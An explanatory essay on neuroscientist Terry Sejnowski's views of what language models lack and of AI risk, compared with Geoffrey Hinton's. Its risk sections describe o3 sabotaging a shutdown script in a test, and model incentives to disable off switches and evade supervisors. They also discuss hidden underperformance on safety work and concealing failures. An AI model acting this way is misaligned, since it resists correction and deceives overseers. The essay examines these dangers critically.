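Sejnowski compared language models to people who have lost the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new lasting memories. The models had to start afresh with each person. He wrote that the next generation would have an equivalent of the hippocampus and keep learning throughout its life.

Zador and colleagues describe a theory in which the brain solves this problem with two stores. The hippocampus records an experience after one or a few exposures and keeps it distinct from similar ones. During sleep it replays the recording, and the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. A network with a single set of weights lacks this protection. If old knowledge depends on a weight of 0.8 and new material pushes it towards 0.2, training on the new material alone will make the old answers worse.

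Companies mostly avoided the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. Since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to save facts about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. Other systems search a collection of documents before they answer, or write notes to themselves in files. Zador and colleagues call these methods workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". That describes the mechanism correctly but understates how well it works. A person with amnesia can manage a good deal with a careful diary. Users can also read, correct or delete a saved note, which is nearly impossible with a change spread over billions of weights.

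Keeping notes is less useful for acquiring a skill. A doctor improves by treating patients, but a model's underlying abilities stay the same until its maker trains it again, however good its notes are. Notes about past mistakes can help it avoid repeating them, but only if it finds the right note at the right time. According to Young's *What AI Still Doesn't Know* (2026), the computer scientist Richard Zemel told an audience at Columbia University in March that the most advanced systems had made only a small start on learning over time.

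### Keeping the thread

GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 words or parts of words at once, and it tended to wander in long conversations. Sejnowski noted that human working memory relies on both electrical activity and longer-lasting chemical processes inside neurons and synapses. He suggested giving the units and weights of a language model a similar range of time scales.

In the simplest version, each weight would have a permanent part and a temporary part that grows with use and then fades. If the temporary part loses 1% of its strength at each step, 37% is left after 100 steps. If it loses 0.01%, 99% is left after 100 steps and 37% after 10,000. A network with both rates of fading could track the current sentence and the general drift of the conversation at the same time.

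In his statement for the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Sejnowski gave an unusual argument that the brain does something like this. In absence epilepsy, which is common in children, a child stares blankly for five to ten seconds while huge, slow bursts of activity sweep across the cortex. Afterwards the child carries on with the conversation as before. If the thread of the conversation existed only as a pattern of electrical activity, the seizure should have wiped it out. Sejnowski therefore suspects that rapid, temporary changes in the synapses preserve it.

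In *Thinking about thinking*, Sejnowski (2025) proposed a mechanism for these changes. When two connected neurons repeatedly fire within ten milliseconds of each other, the synapse between them changes strength. In slices of cortex, 50 or more such pairings have a lasting effect, while the effect of fewer pairings fades over minutes or hours. Most neuroscientists regard this as a way to form long-term memories. Sejnowski's working hypothesis is that it mainly supports temporary memories, and that the travelling waves he is now studying supply the precise timing it requires.

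Engineers solved the practical problem by enlarging the context window, the amount of text a transformer can take into account at once. It has grown from thousands of words or word fragments to millions, and all the text in it stays available to the model. For ordinary conversations, this meets Sejnowski's requirement.

Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that a model can now hold the whole of *The Lord of the Rings* in its short-term memory but starts to perform poorly when too much accumulates there. If a user changes the plan halfway through, for example, the old plan is still in the text. A memory that faded as Sejnowski suggested would clear some of this clutter but also lose details the user might want back.

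### Senses and a body

In 2022 most language models learned only from text. Sejnowski expected this to change and pointed to early systems that linked words with pictures, and to a robot that kept up an internal dialogue while it fetched a glass of water. Leading models now take in images and sound as well as text, but they have hardly any sense of touch, and they still learn mostly from recordings people made rather than from their own actions. A child, as Zador and colleagues point out, has picked up many things before learning the word "heavy", and a human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre.

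A body is harder because nearly every human movement involves many joints and muscles at once. Conventional robots have a central controller that works out what each joint should do. The brain divides the work among layers that run at different speeds, as in the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady. When the head turns, the eyes turn the other way within about ten milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. New glasses make the correction slightly wrong, so the image slips across the retina. The cerebellum detects the slip and adjusts the reflex over hours or days, then passes the new setting to the brainstem, which carries it out at full speed. Zador and colleagues want robots to have a similar arrangement, with fixed safety rules in the lower layers and learned behaviour in the upper ones.

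Legged robots have learned to walk over natural terrain, and an AI system has raced drones as well as human champions. Sejnowski described self-driving cars as a limited version of autonomy and suggested using them to test ideas about embodiment before trying them on humanoid robots. But the flexible body that he had in mind does not yet exist. In a draft dated 1 October 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that no existing system could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They were arguing for more research funding, so they had a reason to stress the gaps, but a robot company could refute their claim with a single unedited video.

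In the workshop report, Fellous and colleagues suppose that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though not sufficient, because the only intelligent agents that everyone recognises have one. The argument is weak, since all those agents are also made of living cells. In the same report, Sejnowski called the reasoning of language models "rudimentary". The workshop took place in August 2025, a month after models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed 14 months later. Reasoning has evidently come much further without a body than he expected. His case for a body is stronger for autonomy, because a machine that can't act on the physical world can't look after itself there.

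### Programmers and childhood

Language models in 2022 depended on a constant supply of carefully chosen data and on programmers to keep improving them. They now depend less on both. A model that learns from rewards produces much of its own training data by attempting a task, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing itself. AI companies also use their models to write much of their code and to help with research. Zador, Fellous and Sejnowski drafted their research programme with help from Claude.

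People nevertheless choose the tasks and rewards, decide when to train a new model, and pay for it. The programme estimates that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same energy would power one for about 285,000 years. AI now does a good part of the programmers' work, but writing a successor's code is different from sustaining oneself, which is the ability Sejnowski wanted to copy from the brain.

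His last requirement concerned growing up. A horse can walk soon after birth, but a human baby is helpless for a long time, during which its brain stays easy to change. The areas that process the senses mature early, while the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, matures only in adulthood. Sejnowski thought that AI might need a longer "childhood" to become autonomous and reach human levels of alignment, meaning that its aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. He told CXOTalk that developers should treat a language model like a child and keep correcting it throughout its life.

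Language models are now trained in stages that slightly resemble a baby's development. Babies watch before they can do much, then learn from the effects of their own actions, and language models first predict other people's text and then learn from rewards. However, the network normally begins with random weights and a fixed structure, and most of its training in how to behave comes after it has learned to predict text. In the workshop report, Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, called values learned this way a "late veneer". Zador and colleagues propose starting with useful structure already in place, as an animal does thanks to its genes. Models have become very capable without a childhood, but having one might still make them more trustworthy, which was half of Sejnowski's reason for wanting it.

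### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) states Sejnowski's points about senses and bodies more precisely. NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to understand the brain. Sejnowski was one of the paper's 27 authors, along with the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The author list is alphabetical after the first four names, so his place in it does not show how much he contributed.

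Sejnowski and his colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with the simplest animals, such as worms, and move on to flies, fish, rodents and primates. They would compare each artificial animal with detailed recordings of the real species' behaviour. The 2023 paper stated that no AI system was close to passing.

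A test of this kind is hard to pass just by talking cleverly, so it usefully complements Turing's. But the result depends heavily on how much behaviour the judges see. *Are brains and AI converging?*, an excerpt from Sejnowski's 2024 book, describes work by Gerald Pao of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, who recorded almost all the neurons of flies and zebrafish larvae together with the animals' movements. Pao's models then generated walking for flies, and escape from low-oxygen water for fish, that Sejnowski called indistinguishable from the real thing. That might count as a pass for one behaviour, but not for a whole fly, which also has to find food, court a mate and cope with situations that nobody recorded.

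Scientists have since mapped all the connections in a fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and simulations based on the map have produced plausible movements. Zador and colleagues think a coarse model of a mouse brain, with around 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years. They concede that a wiring diagram is not enough to reproduce behaviour, and that researchers also need to know how the cells work and have an accurate model of the body.

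The 2023 paper also argued that most of the work in building general AI lies in matching the senses and movements of animals, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. Nearly the reverse has happened, with AI systems reaching expert level in programming and mathematics while an ordinary mouse was still better at getting around a house. An essay on agency in The Transmitter describes a mouse that raids a pantry day after day as far beyond the most sophisticated robots. Starting with animal abilities may still be the best way to build a capable robot, but it was not the shortest way to build a machine that reasons.

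### How his list and his forecasts have aged

Sejnowski has mostly changed the emphasis of his list of what language models lack. The excerpt from the 2024 book repeats the comparison between a language model's loop and the basal ganglia almost word for word. Around the same time, he told UC San Diego that transformers still needed the equivalent of a hippocampus. The 2026 research programme reduces the missing abilities to dealing with the physical world, learning, and using energy and data efficiently. In 2022 he had mentioned energy only in passing. The programme also adds a new gap, that models do not reliably detect the limits of their knowledge. Losing the thread of a conversation is no longer a main complaint.

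His forecasts have been both too cautious and too optimistic. In July 2022 he expected personal assistants based on language models to overtake Siri and Alexa "in a decade or so". ChatGPT appeared four months later and was soon far better at conversation than either. In February 2025 Amazon announced a version of Alexa built on large language models. His forecast about the hippocampus was too optimistic. Several generations of models have come out since 2022, but the report he co-wrote in January 2026 states that language models still have no long-term memories.

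He told CXOTalk that the next breakthrough would be self-generated thought, and that it was probably decades away. OpenAI had already released a model in September 2024 that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and agents have since learned to work for hours without further instructions. These abilities are some of what he had in mind, but he also wanted a machine that goes on thinking about its past and future when it has no task, which ordinary chatbots do not do. His estimate looks too long for extended reasoning and independent work, though it may still be right for thinking without a task.

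In the same interview, he said smaller models with better data would shift the balance from the big technology companies to the businesses that use AI. Small models have become popular, but Zador and colleagues still describe AI capability as concentrated in a few private organisations.

These forecasts are few, but they show a pattern. Sejnowski underestimated what engineers could achieve by enlarging or retraining the transformer, and he was too hopeful when he expected them to copy a mechanism from the brain. He has since become warier of prediction. In *The Power of Learning*, an article for young readers, Sejnowski and Raphael (2026) wrote that predicting the future with AI is "very difficult".

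## Does Sejnowski think superintelligent AI threatens humanity?

Sejnowski thinks that advanced AI is dangerous and that people can learn to control it. He does not treat human extinction as likely, and he has argued against halting research to prevent it. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, while Sejnowski gives no figure in his main statements on the subject.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk that humans will go extinct or permanently lose control over the future.

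### His statements since 2015

In 2015 the online magazine Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Sejnowski (2015) titled his answer *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*. He was just as optimistic in *The Deep Learning Revolution*. In the excerpt that Technica Curiosa published as *Terry Sejnowski on the Future of Machine Learning* (2018), he wrote that the new technologies would be disruptive but "aren't existential threats", and that they would help people live longer and prosper.

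He was writing about self-driving cars, programs that look for lung cancer in scans, household assistants, and IBM's Watson, which had beaten a champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He pointed out that people still had to ask Watson questions and choose among its recommendations. His 2018 verdict therefore covers tools that need instructions and does not address systems that plan and act without supervision.

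Hinton left Google in early May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. *A Conversation with AI Founder Sienowski* (Zhang, 2023), an interview with Sejnowski that Tencent News published at the end of that month, reported that the two men had recently discussed the threat in private many times. The English version is a machine translation, as the spelling of Sejnowski's name shows, so its wording is approximate. Sejnowski said that he was not worried himself but was glad that Hinton was, because Hinton was clever enough to find out whether there was anything to worry about. He also said of the models, "I don't deny that they are dangerous", and wanted people to think seriously about the worst case.

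Zhang asked whether humans were only a transitional stage in the evolution of intelligence, an idea that Hinton had raised earlier that month. Sejnowski replied that this was possible, but that it was too early to tell. He was calm even though he saw nothing that would prevent general AI from arriving. This separates him from sceptics such as the computer scientist Cal Newport, who argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence.

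On 6 October 2024 Sejnowski published a newsletter instalment called "Superintelligent AI", subtitled "Is AI an existential threat?" The newsletter accompanied his book *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, which came out three weeks later. He addresses the question most directly in the book's passage on superintelligence, which Built In reprinted as *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024). He wrote that imagining the worst cases and making contingency plans was "probably a good idea", and that people should proceed "not with alarm but caution". He expected AI to have a dark side, as physics had when it produced the atomic bomb. He also expected superintelligence to improve health and wealth, and perhaps to prevent disasters that humans would otherwise cause.

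In 2025 the host of the Salk Institute podcast asked Sejnowski what he would say to people who felt anxious about AI. He answered that every technology has good and bad uses, and that societies respond with rules, treaties and lessons in school. The description of Closer To Truth's video interview *Terrence Sejnowski on AI* mentions dangers that "we must confront" and includes the question of how to steer AI responsibly. In May 2026 the notes for the Eye On A.I. podcast episode *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* summed up his opinion of ChatGPT as "not a threat to humanity". That wording is the podcast's, and it refers to a chatbot, not superintelligence.

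In 2018 Sejnowski dismissed the idea that the systems he was describing posed an existential threat. Since 2023 he has called AI dangerous but treated the danger as manageable. When he describes the worst case, he usually means people misusing AI. He asked Zhang, for example, whether "bad guys" could do real harm to civilisation with it. He has said much less about a system escaping everyone's control, the outcome that worries Hinton most.

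### Petitions and pauses

Three public statements have divided AI researchers. In March 2023 an open letter called on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 a third statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton signed the second and the third.

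Sejnowski's interviews and book don't show whether he signed any of them, but they do show what he thought of the demands. He told Zhang that it was "ridiculous" to pause and cap the size of networks. In his book he wrote that nobody needed a moratorium to think through the dangers, that no one was predicting an evil superintelligence within six months, and that research would carry on elsewhere if Western scientists stopped. The 2025 ban also conflicts with this position. He could consistently have signed the sentence about extinction, since he too compares AI with nuclear weapons and wants people to prepare for the worst.

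His point about six months misses the purpose of the letter. Its organisers wanted laboratories to use that time to agree on safety rules, and did not predict a disaster within it. They asked for a pause that included every major developer and that outsiders could check. He had better reason to doubt that this would happen. Hinton doubted it too, saying in May 2023 that it might be sensible to stop but naive to expect anyone to do so. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later.

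Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a position close to Sejnowski's. It concludes that the risk from highly capable AI is real but not yet pressing, and that researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. It also argues that safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. This argument depends heavily on how near that point is, and AI has advanced very fast since 2023.

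### Why Hinton expects machines to seek control

For most of his career, Hinton thought computer models were less powerful than brains. MIT Sloan reported in May 2023 that he had come to see AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". One reason was how easily copies of a digital network can share learning. When thousands of copies each learn something different, engineers can combine the changes to their weights so that every copy gains all of it. People share knowledge more slowly because they have to explain it to one another in sentences.

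Greater knowledge alone would not make a machine dangerous. Hinton's second step concerns subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts to achieve its main one. Someone who wants to fly to Europe, for example, first has to get to the airport. In a July 2025 conversation summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he predicted that AI will develop the subgoals of gaining power and preserving itself, because both help with almost any other goal. He gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe within 20 years.

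A simple calculation shows why the main goal hardly matters. Suppose that an agent has a task that takes ten days, and that on any day there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off. Its chance of finishing is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If the agent could disable the switch without being noticed, its chance of finishing the task would be 100%. With the switch intact, its chance of finishing a 30-day task is only 21%, and the advantage of disabling the switch grows with the length of the task. The figures are the same whether the agent is designing a vaccine or sorting invoices, and it would have this incentive even if it did not fear death or want power for its own sake.

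The calculation assumes that the agent values only finishing the task. If it also gives enough weight to stopping when asked, disabling the switch no longer has an advantage. Hinton's argument therefore describes an incentive that designers have to overcome, and experiments are needed to find out whether real systems act on it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 some mathematics problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. Palisade suggested that training might have rewarded the model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

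Hinton's third step is to ask, in an interview quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, how many cases anyone knows of in which a less smart thing controls a much smarter one. His usual example is a baby, which gets its way because evolution gave its mother a strong wish to look after it. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts.

Hinton's percentages are much less exact than his argument. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called his estimate of 10% to 20% a gut feeling. He also separated the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI deciding that it no longer needs people. Sejnowski's comparisons with other technologies apply least well to the second danger.

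In his book, Sejnowski finds it curious that some of the people most afraid of superintelligence also deny that language models are intelligent. This criticism may apply to some of them, but not to Hinton, who thinks the models understand what they say and is afraid partly for that reason.

### Do the models have agendas of their own?

Sejnowski wrote in his 2022 paper that "Current LLMs do not have their own agendas". This was a fair description of GPT-3, which only answered prompts. If the models have no agendas, they have no reason to take control from anyone.

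But he then proposed that engineers add goals and motivation, which are among the seven things he thought language models lacked. He told Zhang that a value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is, was "the missing part". He also thought it almost certain that the brain parts still missing, including those for long-term memory and emotion, would be added within ten years. He therefore regarded the lack of goals and motivation that made the models of 2022 seem safe as a defect, and expected it to be gone by about 2033. Hinton's timetable is similar, and the two men disagree mainly about control. Fortune reported that Hinton thought AI with humanlike abilities could arrive in ten years or less, and that he found the rapid progress of AI agents particularly frightening.

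Reward learning can also produce something like an agenda that nobody intended. Suppose that an agent can either send its work through a supervisor, who stops half the jobs, or go round the supervisor. A finished job earns a reward of 1 and a stopped job earns nothing. With enough practice, the agent learns that the first route is worth 0.5 on average and the second is worth 1. If it then chooses between them with the formula that language models use to pick words, at a temperature of 0.25, it goes round the supervisor

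e^(1/0.25) / (e^(1/0.25) + e^(0.5/0.25)) ≈ 88%

of the time. Nobody gave it the aim of avoiding supervision.

The trainers can correct this with a penalty that makes the supervised route the better one. The penalty has to be above 0.5 if they notice every evasion, and above 5 if they notice one in ten. Training by reward and punishment is therefore limited by how well the trainers can see what the agent did.

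Some unintended preferences would be hard to see. A developer could look for them by giving a model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. If the model consistently did worse when the work was described as safety research, and did not disclose this, it would have an agenda in the sense of a consistent preference that its users had not asked for. It would not necessarily be seeking power, because it might object to the work as a conscientious person might. But an open refusal would be much safer, since the developer could see it and respond.

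In Palisade's experiment, o3 sabotaged the script against its instructions, which is a real case of behaviour that nobody had asked for. The sabotage was rare, and it doesn't necessarily mean that o3 wanted to survive. If Palisade's explanation is right, training had taught o3 to get round obstacles, much as the agent in the example learns to get round its supervisor.

Cheating requires even less of an agenda, and no long-term plan. It usually means a system has found a way to get credit without doing the job as intended. But a model that never cheated could still have other hidden faults, such as quietly doing less than it can.

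Sejnowski has a possible answer in his comparison with childhood. People have their own goals, and most learn to respect others as they grow up. He thought in 2022 that a longer "childhood" might help to align AI with human values, and he told Zhang that GPT-3 had no parents to guide it. Hinton instead compares present-day AI to a tiger cub, which is charming while it is small but has to be safe when it is grown. A careful upbringing works on human children partly because they are born with social instincts and never become vastly more capable than every adult around them. If Hinton is right, AI needs such instincts before its upbringing begins. Sejnowski would presumably agree in part, since the research programme he helped to write proposes starting a network with useful structure already in place.

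### Learning to fly

Sejnowski's favourite comparison is with the Wright brothers' first controlled, powered flight in 1903. In the 2022 paper he wrote that flight control was "gradually refined by crashes". In March 2023 he told the Salk Institute that language models had reached the same stage as the Wright brothers, "off the ground, at low speeds". Two months later he told Zhang that AI had just taken off, that nobody yet knew how to control it, and that finding out would take the next ten years.

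Sejnowski's analogy is partly right as history. The aeroplane of 1903 was very unstable, and the Wrights spent the next two years developing a practical version, testing it over a field near Dayton, Ohio. But they had also worked on control before they added an engine. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, had died in a crash in 1896, and they concluded that keeping a flying machine balanced was the main unsolved problem. They tested their solutions on a kite and then on gliders from 1899 to 1902. If the analogy followed this history strictly, AI developers would learn to control weak systems before building powerful ones, but in Sejnowski's version the take-off comes first.

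Crashes improved aviation because each one was limited. When an aeroplane came down, engineers could study the wreckage and change the next design, and everybody who had not been on board was still alive to fly in it. Suppose that a new technology has a 10% chance of failure at first, and that engineers halve the chance after each failure. After three failures it is down to 1.25%. If the first failure is one that nobody can recover from, the engineers never get to make the first improvement. With ten successive systems and a 10% chance of such a failure each time, the chance of getting through all ten is only

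0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

People who share Hinton's fears think that losing control of a superintelligence would be a failure of this sort. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article about the alarm of September 2026, turned the comparison with aircraft against the AI industry. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not know how to make it safe.

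The analogy still holds despite this objection if small failures give good warning of large ones, and there is some reason to think they do. Chatbots flattered their users before anyone relied on AI agents to run long projects, so researchers had the chance to measure the problem. Palisade caught o3's sabotage in a test, where it did no harm. Sejnowski's approach also suits failures that nobody could have predicted from theory, and in both the interview and the book he stresses how little anyone can foresee. He noted in 2023 that nobody had set out to give the models some of their abilities, such as writing computer programs.

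But an AI model, unlike a crashed aeroplane, might hide the cause of its failure. If it deliberately did poor work, its users might think the task had been too hard for it. Aircraft became safer because failures led to repairs, but people cannot repair faults that a system conceals from them. Sejnowski's analogy therefore depends on whether people will continue to notice AI's failures while they are still small.

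### Bombs, the internet and good luck

In both the interview and the book, Sejnowski also compares AI to nuclear weapons and the internet. Physicists built a bomb that could destroy a city, and governments then agreed to limit such weapons. The risk that the internet might spread false stories did not stop its development, and he now depends on it for much of his life. He concluded in 2024 that if people could control nuclear weapons and adapt to the internet, "we should be able to live with AI".

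It is encouraging that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but 80 years is a short record for a rare event. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating such chances from the record alone. After 80 years without a nuclear war, the chance of getting through the next n years without one is

(80 + 1) / (80 + n + 1)

For n = 80 this is 81/161, or about 50%. The rule leaves out everything else known about nuclear weapons, so it isn't a reliable forecast, but it shows that 80 quiet years are compatible with a large risk. There have also been narrow escapes. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged that it was false.

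Nuclear weapons also differ from the machines Hinton imagines because they cannot plan. Governments can count warheads and watch test sites without the weapons trying to evade inspection. The comparison works well for people using AI to do harm, which is the danger Sejnowski mostly discusses, but it helps little with a machine that resists control.

Sejnowski wrote that the internet's architects had hoped for a purer form of democracy and failed to anticipate fake news and echo chambers, and that nobody can imagine the long-term consequences of language models either. If the consequences are that hard to foresee, people have no more reason to be confident of a good outcome than of a bad one. The internet's history does support his claim that societies can withstand a great deal of unexpected harm and adapt afterwards, but they could do so because none of the harm was final.

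He also quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. Sejnowski offers this as guidance for the AI age, but it could equally describe what his opponents want to avoid.

### Whose forecast deserves trust?

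The only numbers in Sejnowski's discussion of superintelligence come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, and later reported in The Economist. The figures he cites cover 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Sejnowski noted that the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe or extinction from AI were almost ten times higher than the superforecasters', and that the experts did not change their minds when they learned what the superforecasters thought.

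| Median estimate for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Sejnowski found the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates unexplained, and pointed out that guesses made without data rest only on what people already believed. This is a good reason to distrust the experts' figures, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' figures and to his own optimism. Even the lower estimate is not very comforting, since a 0.38% chance of losing all eight billion people alive today equals about 30 million expected deaths.

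The forecasters' record on AI has also become easier to judge since his book appeared. In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups expected much slower progress, especially the superforecasters. The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, but the result weakens the case for deferring to them on AI in particular.

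Several things could explain the gap that puzzled Sejnowski. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its risks. Experts inside the companies also see systems before anyone else does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that laboratory employees are often warning about progress that the public and the government cannot see. But their employers may profit if people believe their products are immensely powerful.

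In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some people suspected a marketing exercise because the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios replied that influential researchers had held the same view for years. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

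Sejnowski could accept Christiano's conditional warning. He has never argued that people would be safe without working on control, and he told Zhang that they would need ten years to learn how to control AI. But he assumes they will have those ten years, while Christiano fears that AI will start improving itself in a rapid cycle, which could leave them less time. AI companies already rely on their models for much of their programming and some of their research, so this possibility deserves more attention than Sejnowski has given it.

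### What would count for or against him

Sejnowski's view implies several predictions, although he has not listed them. If he is right, developers should find serious faults while systems are still weak enough to correct, and repairs should keep working as the systems improve. Rates of cheating and hidden underperformance should fall with each generation of models, including unreleased ones, and monitors should catch more of what remains. A few years of such results would support his view much better than the absence of a disaster so far, which anyone would expect before a first disaster, whatever the risk.

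Opposite results would count against him, especially if faults became harder to find as models became more capable. A single bad model would not settle the matter, because its successor might do better.

The most direct test would follow Sejnowski's own roadmap. Researchers could make two versions of one model and give only the second goals that last from day to day and a memory that keeps learning. They could then give both versions the same long tasks and try to stop or correct them halfway through. If the second version was no more likely to resist, Sejnowski would have good evidence that goals can be added without a loss of control. If it resisted more often, he would have to explain why engineers should build it.

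Such a test would need a very large number of runs. If researchers see no failures in n independent trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand runs without resistance would show that the rate was under one in 1,000, so an agent that does a million jobs a day could still resist up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

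## Which dangers does Sejnowski take seriously, and how would he regulate AI?

Sejnowski spends much of his time with general audiences, when discussing the dangers of AI, on ordinary harms such as invented facts, biased decisions and disrupted careers. In Bloomberg's *How Chat GPT and AI interact with the World* (2024), a radio interview on the day his book came out, he said he was really concerned about "unintended consequences" and that nobody, not even Hinton, can predict them. He called regulation "absolutely essential" and thought the people who build AI should regulate it.

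### Errors, bias and misplaced trust

Language models sometimes produce invented facts in a confident tone, which researchers call hallucination. Sejnowski told CXOTalk that people do something similar when they fill gaps in their memory, and that hallucination can be useful to poets and advertising writers. For factual questions, he proposed a second program that would check the model's claims and find sources for them.

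Chatbots that search the web and link to pages already work a little like this. How much a checker helps depends on its own mistakes. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 claims are false, and that the checker catches eight of them but also rejects 5% of the 90 true ones. It passes 87.5 claims on average, two of them false, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. The remaining errors could be more dangerous, because readers who rely on the checker have less reason to check the claims themselves. Checking is also easy to skip, as when NeurIPS accepted papers in 2025 with invented references that a quick search would have exposed.

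A review of Sejnowski's book for Learning & the Brain, which runs conferences for teachers, described his remedy differently, in the reviewer's own words, as "verification as a daily habit". That leaves the checking to readers, whereas the remedy Sejnowski gave CXOTalk relies on a machine.

Sejnowski traces bias to incomplete or skewed data. His example was face recognition, which worked less well on black faces because the training sets contained too few of them. Developers can choose their data more carefully and make fairness one of the network's training goals. He pointed out that fairness and performance can conflict, so somebody has to weight them, perhaps equally or 90% to 10%.

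The choice of weights can decide the result. Imagine a program that recognises 98% of faces from a group that makes up 80% of its users, and 83% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is 95%, with a gap of 15 points. A second program recognises 93% of faces in both groups. A developer could score them with

score = w × accuracy − (1 − w) × gap

With w = 0.9, the first program scores higher, 84.0 to 83.7, and the gap remains. With w = 0.5, the second scores higher, 46.5 to 40. Sejnowski says people already make trade-offs like this without stating them. Writing down the weight at least lets critics challenge it.

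He also told the CXOTalk audience that bias would be easier to fix in a language model than in a person because "we engineered it, we can fix it". That is too confident. The models that gave worse answers to users with little education had learned to do so without anyone designing it, and they already had the right answers, so more data would not obviously have helped. His other remedy, correcting a model throughout its life as a parent corrects a child, depends on who does the correcting. An essay in The Transmitter warns against assuming that everything about humans is safe, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot may have picked up its hostility from people's behaviour on social media.

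Sejnowski is least cautious about therapy. He told both interviewers about a study in which most people preferred an AI therapist to a human one, and said they preferred it because a machine does not judge them. He also recalled that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary used ELIZA, the chatbot Weizenbaum wrote, in her lunch breaks. Such reactions to ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum, who later wrote a book arguing that computers should not do a therapist's job. The study of AI therapists measured preference, which is a poor guide here because people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them.

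In medicine, he relies on the doctor to make the final decision. He told CXOTalk that a study in *Nature* had found doctors and an AI system each about 90% accurate at classifying skin lesions, and doctors using the system 98% accurate. The well-known 2017 *Nature* paper on skin lesions compared a network with dermatologists but did not test them together, so he may have been combining it with other work. Having doctors decide with an AI system's help is still reasonable for tasks where the two make different mistakes.

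Sejnowski is more pessimistic about deliberate misuse. He told CXOTalk that there was no easy solution to misinformation, and described detecting manipulated data as an arms race. He suggested tracking where information comes from and teaching more people to judge it critically. The Irish Tech News reviewer otherwise liked the book but said it does not address genuine security concerns such as cybercrime.

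### Work and school

Sejnowski has promised for years that AI will make people smarter. He used the phrase as a title in 2015 and again in an October 2018 essay, where he contrasted optimists with pessimists, who feared lost jobs, and with "fearmongers". His 24 December 2024 newsletter on education is subtitled "AI Can Make Us Smarter".

He also claims that AI makes people more productive, including himself. He wrote *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* with the help of language models, and said it took "about half the time" of his previous book, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). This may be true, but people can misjudge such savings. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer,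 much better tools, it found signs of a speed-up, but many programmers avoided tasks they would have had to do without AI, which made the effect hard to measure.

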